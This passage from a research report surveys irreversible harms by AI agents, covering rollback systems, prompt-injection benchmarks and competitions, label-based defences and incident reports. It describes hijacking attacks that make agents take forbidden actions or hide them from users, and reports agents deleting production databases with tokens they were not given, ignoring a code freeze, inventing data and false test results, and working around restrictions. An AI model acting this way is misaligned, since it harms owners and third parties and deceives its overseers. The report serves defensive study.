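- A physical action, such as giving a drug or opening a valve, changes bodies or materials that have no earlier version to restore.

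Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that developers can connect to agents. Of the 203 tools that change something outside the agent, they labelled 115 (57%) as irreversible. This figure is rough, because when Sufi reviewed a sample with help from an AI model, the new ratings matched the original labels for only 75 of 148 tools, and most of the others received a more severe rating. The count also doesn't measure how often agents use each tool.

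The 57% doesn't measure integrity failures alone, because the "irreversible" label also covers disclosure to outsiders. Some integrity failures are permanent because they disclose information. For example, an agent that sends an email without permission has taken an unauthorised action, which is irreversible because someone has read the email.

The usual remedy for actions like these is compensation, which *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) calls "weaker than prevention" in its discussion of payments, messages, disclosures and physical actions. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that a refund is a separate operation with its own permissions and ways of failing. Compensation can also succeed and still leave damage, which *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026)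 calls "phantom compensation". For example, an agent might cancel a mistaken hotel booking after the traveller has already given up a room elsewhere.

False payments are harder to reverse than changes to a backed-up file, but often easier to compensate for than leaks of personal data. If a bank or insurer refunds a false payment in full, the firm has lost little except time, but no payment can make a leaked diagnosis secret again.

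### Research on undo and rollback for agents

Monitoring with rollback was among the most common requests in the replies to NIST that Wallsten and Oh Lam reviewed. Researchers have tried restoring an earlier state after a mistake, holding actions back until a whole task is ready, and blocking actions that they know no way to undo.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a checkpoint of the agent's context and the files in its working folder at each decision the model makes. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint, and the software restores both the context and the files. The agent also writes itself a note about what went wrong so that it doesn't repeat the mistake.

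Zhuang and colleagues found that letting an agent using GPT-5.4 rewind both its context and its files raised its success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Restoring only the context lowered it to 43.9%, worse than no rewind at all. They also took 50 runs in which an agent had repeatedly failed and restarted each one both with and without the ability to rewind. The agent completed 30% of them when it could rewind and 8% when it couldn't.

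One task shows why restoring a true copy is better than repairing the damage later. An agent had to preserve six deliberately damaged test files, but it ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote them. Without rewind, the agent made new damaged files that the software correctly rejected, but their contents didn't match the originals. With rewind, the agent recovered the original files and kept its useful work from before the mistake.

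The system can restore only files in the working folder. Zhuang and colleagues write that network requests and calls to outside services "cannot be undone". Their experiments measure whether agents finish tasks, so a deleted file that no test checks could go unnoticed.

For actions outside the folder, holding them back is more promising. In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then sends a confirmation email. The flight is refundable, the hotel charges a cancellation fee, and nobody can unsend the email. Atomix makes the bookings at once but holds the email until the whole group of actions is ready to commit. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

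In a test with 1,000 emails, Atomix blocked all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should. Mohammadi and colleagues also gave each tool call a 30% chance of a random fault. Atomix then completed 57% of customer service tasks without leaving errors behind, while six other methods completed between 0% and 7%. A simpler method that replays saved checkpoints reached 53%, which is no real difference with only 30 tasks. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is therefore in holding back irreversible actions, not in recovering from ordinary faults.

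This protection is limited because developers must label irreversible actions in advance, and Atomix does not judge whether an action makes sense. If an agent has accepted a false invoice as genuine, the payment will go out as soon as the task is ready to commit, unless a separate check catches it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system that holds outside effects until it has checked the whole task, but it cannot simply undo them once it has released them.

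Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, took the stricter approach of refusing actions that have no acceptable way back. Before each state-changing action, their software looks for a sequence of steps π that would undo it. Every step *u* gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. A step that restores the old state fully scores close to 1, one that loses something, such as a cancellation fee, scores less, and an irreversible one scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step:

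φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

The software blocks the action if this score is below 0.80. Kang and colleagues tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. On the airline tasks, four of the models raised their average task scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. One of the stronger models dropped from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks.

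These scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm, so an agent with a lower score might still make fewer harmful mistakes. The scores drop because much useful work ends in an action that nobody can fully reverse, and an agent that isn't allowed to take such actions can't finish that work.

A more complete solution would need help from banks, shops and other outside services. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that these services keep an agent's changes tentative until someone confirms them, or provide a way to compensate for them. They would also attach a task's ID to everything it sets off, so that they could reverse all its effects together. An owner can't add this alone, because the services themselves would have to be redesigned. Somebody would also still have to notice the mistake while the changes were tentative or reversible.

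### Disclosures that nobody can reverse

Holding back an agent's actions also protects secrets, since an unsent email discloses nothing. But an agent can leak data without appearing to change anything. If it puts a password into the web address it visits, the website's owner receives the password, even though the agent's tool only fetched a page.

Waghmare and Sufi tested an approval rule on recordings of earlier agent runs. Once an agent had read any data, the rule required approval for calls that could send data out, including web visits, unless the destination was on an approved list. In all 29 runs where they could link a successful attack to a particular action, the rule would have held that action for approval. A rule covering only state-changing actions would have held 18 of the 29. The entire difference came from treating web visits as possible leaks. A limit on state-changing tools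 can therefore miss leaks, which are the hardest kind of harm to reverse.

Personal data is the most familiar example. A leaked medical history can't be replaced the way a card number can, and it may stay sensitive for life. Encryption can prevent much of this harm, but only if it is in place before the leak and the thief doesn't also get the key.

Stolen model weights are just as hard to recall. A developer can cancel a stolen key to its online service, because the service checks the key at every request. But anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model without that check or the developer's monitoring, and can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Training a replacement doesn't disable the stolen copy, which is one reason developers have rules for protecting weights. The copy loses commercial value as better models appear, but it remains as capable as when it was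 stolen.

Dangerous technical findings are even harder to contain, because someone who understands a method may not need a file. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and pose no immediate threat to the public.

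Both companies had reported the findings to the US government. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Nobody has reported a leak, so the case shows only how the companies protect information that could not be made secret again after one.

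Secrecy may only delay attacks, because others can find the same weaknesses. The lasting remedy is to replace the affected cryptography with post-quantum standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics. The two companies have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. Otto reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) that US officials also see no immediate threat, but that researchers expect attacks to improve. Being able to switch methods quickly therefore matters more than trusting any one method.

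Replacing broken cryptography works better for integrity than for confidentiality. Digital signatures show that a software update or payment order is genuine. If attackers learn to forge an old kind of signature, systems can stop accepting it, and new forgeries of that kind will fail. But attackers can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. The National Security Agency says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications, as DiMolfetta reported in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (2026). New encryption will protect later messages but not those already copied.

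## Controlled tests: what hijacked agents do and what defences prevent

To measure how easily attackers can hijack an agent, researchers plant hostile text in material it reads. Most report one success rate covering every kind of harm, but a few report leaks and unauthorised actions separately.

### Leaks and forbidden actions in AgentSecBench

*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) introduces three tests, called games. In each, the model receives an honest request from its user along with some untrusted text.

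- Instruction integrity: the model has to summarise a document that also contains an instruction to print a certain marker. The attack succeeds if the marker appears in the answer.
- Retrieval confidentiality: the model answers a question for one customer, but the text in front of it also includes another customer's passphrase. The attack succeeds if the model repeats the passphrase.
- Capability integrity: the model may use only one tool, such as one that creates support tickets, but the text names a forbidden tool, such as one that sends email outside the company. The attack succeeds if the model selects the forbidden tool.

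Alpay and Alpay ran eight cases of each game on two very small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. Each case had a harmless twin with the same request but no hostile text. They scored each game by the attacker's advantage:

Adv = (1/*n*) Σ [*V*(*x*ᵢ¹) − *V*(*x*ᵢ⁰)]

Here *x*ᵢ¹ is the hostile version of case *i*, *x*ᵢ⁰ is the harmless version, and *V* is 1 if the model produces the forbidden output and 0 if it doesn't. The subtraction removes violations the model would have committed anyway. There were none in the 288 harmless runs, so the advantage equals the plain success rate.

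In 16 hostile runs of each game without any defence, the models selected the forbidden action 15 times (93.8%), leaked the passphrase 3 times (18.8%), and never printed the marker.

The highest and lowest rates both come from integrity games, so the property under attack can't fully explain the differences. The attacks were also worded differently. In the action game, the hostile text presented the forbidden tool as the natural next step in the user's task, while in the leak game it was an open request to ignore a boundary. A request for the passphrase that looked like part of the job might have worked more often. The models also only named an action, which no software carried out, and companies would normally build agents on far more capable models.

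### Leaks and forbidden actions in a public competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a much larger test, run as a public competition in March and April 2025. The security company Gray Swan held it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents built on 22 models break their rules, and succeeded more than 60,000 times. The 44 scenarios used simulated tools. Participants could attack directly, by chatting with the agent as its user, or indirectly, by placing instructions in data that the agent would read.

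| Type of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Prohibited content, such as malicious code | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |

Overall, leaks succeeded slightly more often than prohibited actions, partly because participants seem to have used indirect attacks, which were more effective, for a larger share of their attempts at leaks. If the last column is a weighted average of the other two, indirect attacks made up about 42% of attempts at leaks and 36% of attempts at actions. If they had made up 40% of both, actions would have succeeded slightly more often than leaks, at 17.2% against 16.6%.

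Which harm is easier to cause therefore depends on the attacker. Dishonest users succeeded more often at extracting information from an agent than at getting it to take prohibited actions, while the reverse was true for outsiders. Outsiders matter more for an accounts agent that reads email from strangers, and their attacks produced prohibited actions almost a quarter more often than leaks. That gap may not be general, because leaks and actions were tested in different scenarios, which may not have been equally hard.

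The categories also overlap. In one example of a confidentiality breach, a user persuades a medical assistant to make an unauthorised tool call that fetches another patient's records. The leak results from the unauthorised action, as we would expect from the dependence argument.

### Attacks that the user doesn't see

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition that allowed only indirect attacks. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) took part. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times and hijacked every model at least once.

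Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the differences between models did not consistently track capability.

In most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and then gave its user a final answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, an agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of its summary. In another, it posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted the five-star review they asked for. Both are integrity failures, and the misleading report makes the user less likely to discover them while they are still easy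 to fix. Dziemian and colleagues don't divide their results into leaks and actions.

Because of this condition, the published rates understate how often agents did something harmful. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the concealment test in about half of those. Opus 4.5 took the harmful action far less often and met the test in about 24% of those cases.

In other ways the competition was easier for attackers than real life. Attackers could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked for developers' extra filters to be switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an "upper bound" for attacks limited to a single turn. They add that even a low success rate is a real risk for agents that process thousands of outside inputs a day.

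### Success rates from 2025 to late 2026

A low attack success rate can be misleading. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) describes tests of an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Specialists from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for that model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time.

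CAISI also compared five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57% of the time on average. Attackers could often get the agent to download and run a malicious program, but were much less successful with a longer task in which the agent emailed out the user's largest files, deleted the originals and sent a ransom demand. The longer task combined a leak with deletion and required several steps, so its lower success rate doesn't show that leaks are harder to cause. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

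Newer models resist hijacking much better, although an attack's success still depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported the results Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

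Anthropic reported no successful attacks on the later Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. On a general test by Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two other Anthropic models, were 2.6% and 2.8%. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark.

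Attacks on the newest models still succeed in some tests. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor gives agents long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and tests for data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. It reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

Gray Swan now runs its competition repeatedly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, lists theft of private data, destruction of data, system compromise and unintended payments among the harms the competition covers. The overall rates combine these harms, so the drop from 5.5% to 2.0% could reflect fewer leaks, fewer unauthorised actions, or both.

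### From success rates to losses

A success rate is only one of three numbers needed to compare the harm from leaks and unauthorised actions. For each kind of attack, the expected loss over a year is

*E* = *N* × *p* × *A*

where *N* is the number of attacks, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *A* is the average loss from a success. Controlled tests estimate only *p*.

In the 2025 competition, *p* for indirect attacks was 29.8% for leaks and 36.8% for prohibited actions. If real attackers had the same success rates and attempted both equally often, leaks would cause more harm overall as long as the average leak did at least a quarter more damage than the average prohibited action. That could easily be true for an agent that handles medical records and makes only small, refundable payments, but false for one that controls large transfers.

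Competitions can't supply *N* because organisers choose the scenarios and pay participants to break the agents, while criminals choose targets for their own reasons. Simulations can't supply *A* because a simulated payment has no bank that might return the money, and a simulated patient can't be blackmailed. These tests also stop once the attack has succeeded or failed, so they don't measure whether anyone could have repaired the damage.

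### Defences that label data

Developers can have ordinary software decide what an agent may do, instead of relying on the model to resist hostile text. Two systems from 2025 do this by attaching labels to data. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft presented FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

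CaMeL splits the work between two models and a piece of software that runs their plan:

1. One model sees the user's request but none of the untrusted material. It writes a short program that sets out which tools to call.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts values from it, such as an amount or a date.
3. The software runs the program and labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value calculated from several others inherits the restrictions on all of them.
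4. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the developer's rules.

Suppose CaMeL handles the clerk's email with the false invoice. The hidden instruction to forward the firm's contracts can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without seeing the email. But the program still needs an account number to pay, and if the second model takes it from the email, the attacker gets the money. Stopping this takes a rule about where account numbers may come from. A separate rule has to control who may receive the contracts:

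- Integrity rule: pay an account only if every source of its number is trusted.
- Confidentiality rule: send a text only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.

| Proposed tool call | Integrity rule | Confidentiality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the account on the firm's approved supplier list | Allows it | Does not apply |
| Pay the account given in the email | Blocks it | Does not apply |
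| Send the contracts to an outside address that the clerk typed by mistake | Does not apply | Blocks it |

The integrity rule depends on where data came from, and the confidentiality rule depends on where it is going. The confidentiality rule wouldn't block the attacker's account number, because the number isn't secret, and the integrity rule wouldn't block the contracts, because they are genuine.

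FIDES also tracks both kinds of label, but its main model can plan as it goes instead of writing the whole program in advance. Reading untrusted text would then bar the model from actions that need trust, as under Biba's low-water-mark policy. FIDES avoids this in some cases by storing untrusted text in a variable that the main model can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent needs to know something about the text, a separate model without tools can read it and return an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no. The answer may be wrong, but it cannot contain a new instruction.

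Alpay and Alpay's tests of their defences also show that integrity and confidentiality need separate protection. Each figure below is out of 16 hostile runs.

| Defence in *AgentSecBench* | Passphrase leaked | Forbidden action selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 |
| Markers around untrusted text, with a warning | 9 | 11 |
| Filter for suspicious wording | 2 | 0 |
| Removal of other customers' records | 0 | 16 |
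| Removal of forbidden tool names | 3 | 0 |
| Combined defences | 0 | 0 |

Removing other customers' records stopped every leak but none of the forbidden actions, while removing the names of forbidden tools stopped every forbidden action but had no effect on leaks. This split is partly by design, since Alpay and Alpay built each of these defences for one game. The markers tripled the number of leaks compared with no defence.

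Alpay and Alpay give a formula that explains why a defence should do more than warn the model. Let *q* be the chance that the forbidden item is still visible to the model, *p* the chance that the model uses it when it is visible, and *δ* the chance that the model produces it without seeing it. If a final check misses a forbidden action with probability *r*, the risk that the action goes ahead is at most

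*r* × [*q* × *p* + (1 − *q*) × *δ*]

A warning leaves *q* at 1 and can at best lower *p*. Removing the item lowers *q*, and checking tool calls before they run lowers *r*. Checks are easier to write for actions than for secrets, because software can compare a tool call with a list of permitted ones, whereas a model might leak a secret in different words. But a list of permitted tools won't catch a payment to the wrong account.

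These defences also prevent agents from doing some useful work. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Costa and colleagues found that hiding untrusted text in variables widened the range of AgentDojo tasks that an agent could complete securely. Both systems still have trouble with requests like "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text has to determine the actions.

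Labels also don't prevent some integrity failures. Qu and colleagues credit CaMeL with fully enforcing instruction integrity and data flow integrity, but not judgment integrity or tool integrity. An agent protected by CaMeL could still give a flattering paper too high a score, because a biased score needs no unauthorised tool call. CaMeL also relies on tools working as described. Qu and colleagues compared 11 defences, including newer ones for agents that install add-ons from outside contributors, and none enforced all four kinds of integrity.

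Later work extended the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen, which is difficult because such agents normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster and colleagues have a trusted model write a complete plan in advance, with branches for what the screen might show. This stops hostile text from adding new steps, but the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a standard set of computer tasks. An attacker who controls part of the screen can also change what it shows so that the agent takes the wrong branch, even though the trusted model approved every step in that branch.

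## Case reports: damage by agents that nobody attacked

Unlike controlled tests, reports of real incidents can sometimes show what the damage cost and whether anyone repaired it. The agents below caused damage with no attacker involved, while doing work that someone had given them in good faith.

These reports are imperfect evidence. Most come from an angry customer or from a company defending its product, and the two often disagree. The reports also overrepresent deletions relative to silent corruption, because owners can only report damage they have noticed.

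### PocketOS: a database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. According to Crane, it then took these steps:

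1. The agent ran into a mismatch in its login credentials.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an access token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
4. It used the token to send Railway a single deletion request. Railway's software carried out the request immediately, without asking for confirmation.

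The volume held both the production database and the backups Crane was relying on. The newest other copy Crane could find was three months old.

Crane did not know that a token for managing domains could also delete storage, and wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives a slightly different account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He explains that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made that the easiest choice. In both versions, the agent only had to read a file to gain the right to delete the database. Storing the token insecurely led to an integrity failure, although no outsider ever saw it.

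Written rules didn't prevent the deletion. PocketOS had given the agent safety rules for the project, and when the agent replied afterwards, it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unless the user requested them. It also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and hadn't checked. Crane calls this reply a confession. It is a plausible reconstruction, but the model generated it after the deletion, as it would any other text, so it isn't a record of the cause.

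Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored the three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

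Railway recovered the data. On Sunday, Crane posted that Cooper had restored it within 30 minutes of learning about the deletion, as Leib (2026) reported for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Cooper confirmed this, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure or natural disaster, separate from the backups that customers set up. Crane's original post, which Leib says had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Wednesday, described a loss that turned out to be temporary.

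The repair took half an hour once the right person was involved, but the rental firms had gone without their recent records for well over a day. In the loss model, nearly all the harm came from *h* × *t*, the harm per hour multiplied by the hours it lasted, and very little from unrecoverable data.

PocketOS could not have counted on this outcome. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had made the same kind of deletion request without any agent, as antjanlaban (2026) describes in *Postgress volume lost*. Two volumes were in conflict, and the customer deleted the one that held a production database by mistake. A Railway employee replied that such requests deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Only deletions made in Railway's dashboard could be cancelled within 48 hours. The disaster backups may have been able to save that database too, but a customer who believed the reply would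 have stopped asking. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to deletion requests sent by software.

### Replit: deleted records and invented ones

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from Replit. Replit's platform lets people create software by describing it in ordinary language. SaaStr reports that after nine days of work the agent deleted the production database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

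The agent could do this because the app used one database for both development and live data. SaaStr accepts some of the blame because its staff had never imagined that the two shared a database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze was only a message to the model, and nothing in Replit's system enforced it.

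The agent had caused problems before the deletion. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that it kept covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and gave false results for a software test. In a video, Lemkin also said the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people.

Invented data is harder to notice than deleted data, because an app may work normally with a database of fictional people. Rollback doesn't help much if the restored copy was made after the agent added the false records.

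Rollback restored the deleted records. The agent had written that rollback was impossible in this case and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but on 19 July Lemkin reported that this was wrong and that the records were back. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering them manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in the Spanish-language blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit.

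SaaStr writes that the agent's false information nearly prevented the recovery. If Lemkin had believed it and given up, a recoverable loss could have become permanent. Lemkin told Fortune that someone who knew how unreliable the agent's statements were would have challenged the claim. The same caution applies to its statement that it had "panicked" on seeing empty results from the database, since an agent that was wrong about whether a backup existed is also an unreliable source on its own reasons.

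Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to separate development databases from production ones. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that, according to Masad, the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which may explain its false answer about rollback. NDTV reported that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund and said that users could restore Replit's backups with one click.

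Replit announced a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes and thought that separate databases would have prevented the loss, but it doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

### An outage at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has an agent called Kiro that writes and changes software. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro resolve a problem in a system that customers use to view their cloud costs. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The system was down for 13 hours.

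Employees told the newspaper that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers using them. Changes like these normally needed a second person's approval, but the engineers hadn't asked for it.

Amazon blames misconfigured access controls rather than AI. It says the interruption was brief and affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the problem. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

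Both accounts can be true. The agent may have chosen a drastic fix, and overly broad permissions may have let it proceed. Neither account mentions any lost data, so the failure briefly made a service unavailable but did little lasting damage.

They disagree more sharply about a second incident, which three employees linked to an older Amazon tool. Amazon first told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a service that customers use, and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

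### Files deleted in bulk

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. That is about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching to intervene. The developer later removed the post, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, so the case depends on one person's account.

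SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the developer had asked the agent to repair software that analyses old stock option prices. Most of the work went well, but one job was to rebuild a testing environment containing junctions, which are Windows pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files. The French-language report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* traces the deletion to a clean-up script that the agent had written itself.

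The deletion also damaged the project's repository, the store of earlier versions that programmers normally use to undo a mistake. Nobody could recover the file history, and other Reddit users criticised the developer for having no copy on a remote server. The agent had permission to change files on the computer, including both the work and its only backup.

A similar mistake ended better for the owner of the website DataTalks.Club. Claude Code was cleaning up duplicate resources in the owner's cloud account when it received a file describing the existing setup. It then issued a command to destroy everything the file described so that it could rebuild the setup correctly. Tom's Hardware reported that this wiped out two websites, a database with two and a half years of records, and the snapshots the owner had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about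 a day.

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported a much more damaging deletion. Its sources said a production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality series for the broadcaster TV4. The agent had then erased the whole season, many hundreds of days of work. TV4 confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

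TV4 then investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) also reports the broadcaster's denial. Because the claim that an agent deleted the edit comes from anonymous sources and conflicts with TV4's official finding, it shouldn't count as an established case of damage by an agent.

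Both sides agree that the edit is gone. The backup failed, but the raw footage survived, so editors have to cut the season again. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reports that the premiere, which had been about a month away, will now take place in 2027. Whoever or whatever deleted the files, a team can remake this kind of work from its raw material, but it may take months.

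### Harm to people who never used the agent

The owners of these systems had chosen to use an agent, or had chosen a supplier that did, but an agent's actions can also harm people who made no such choice. The drivers who arrived to collect cars on that Saturday in April had no dealings with Cursor, and probably none with PocketOS.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. It describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and work inside the company. In most of these cases, the model met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

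In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. If detectives had taken the tip seriously, they could have spent that time following a false lead.

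The false tip was an integrity failure in the agent's actions, and it put false information into someone else's records. It deleted nothing, so Anthropic had no missing data to notice. The case is therefore more like the clinic's silently altered dosages than a deleted database.

In a smaller case from Australia in August 2026, an agent handling a gym booking caused another customer to lose a place on the waiting list and could not reverse the change. The same mistake on a waiting list for surgery or housing could be serious. The person who loses the place may also never learn that an agent was involved, and so have no reason to complain.

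### Which harms were reversed

| Case | What came back, and how | What did not come back |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | All the data, through the hosting provider | The rental firms' lost weekend |
| Replit | The deleted records, through rollback | The time spent on the recovery and on invented data |
| AWS | The service, after 13 hours | Access to cost information during those hours |
| DataTalks.Club | The database, with help from Amazon's support staff | About a day of normal service |
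| 48,218 files | No reported recovery | The project's file history |
| Swedish series (agent's role disputed) | Nothing from backup, but editors can use the raw footage | Months of editing and the 2026 premiere |
| False police tip | Nothing to restore | Two months in which nobody corrected it |
| Gym booking | Nothing that the agent could restore | Another customer's place on the waiting list |

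All three deleted databases were restored. This supports Clive Robinson's point that owners can repair lost integrity, whereas no hosting provider could have undone a leak of customer records. In the PocketOS and DataTalks.Club cases, however, the owners' backups were lost along with the data, so recovery depended on the hosting provider, an option the developer who lost 48,218 files did not have.

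The harm depended on how soon the data was restored, as well as on whether a copy existed. Railway restored PocketOS's data in half an hour, but the rental firms had already faced a Saturday without it. Lemkin had a working rollback all along, but he could have missed it if he had trusted the agent.

The false tip and the gym booking were different because the damage, though small, was in systems that belonged to other people, and the agent's owner had no earlier state to restore. The owner could only ask the police to discard the tip or the gym to give back the place. Someone had to notice the mistake first, and the people best placed to notice it didn't know that an agent had acted.

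### Are these ordinary failures of access control and backup?

Amazon makes this objection about its own outage, arguing that a misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool or none. People do make such mistakes, as the Railway customer did when deleting the wrong volume. After the Replit incident, Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, told TechTarget that organisations should enforce the controls professional developers already know, and never rely on AI guardrails alone.

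The objection is largely right about prevention. A token limited to managing domains would have protected PocketOS, and a separate development database would have protected Lemkin. A second engineer might have stopped Kiro, and a remote copy would have saved the 48,218 files. These measures are not new and do not require a better model.

These were integrity failures even if the objection is right, since a wrongly deleted database has lost its integrity whether a person or an agent deleted it. But the objection challenges the idea that agents make integrity failures worse. If careful owners can prevent most of the damage with familiar measures, the extra danger may come from careless deployment and may shrink as companies gain experience.

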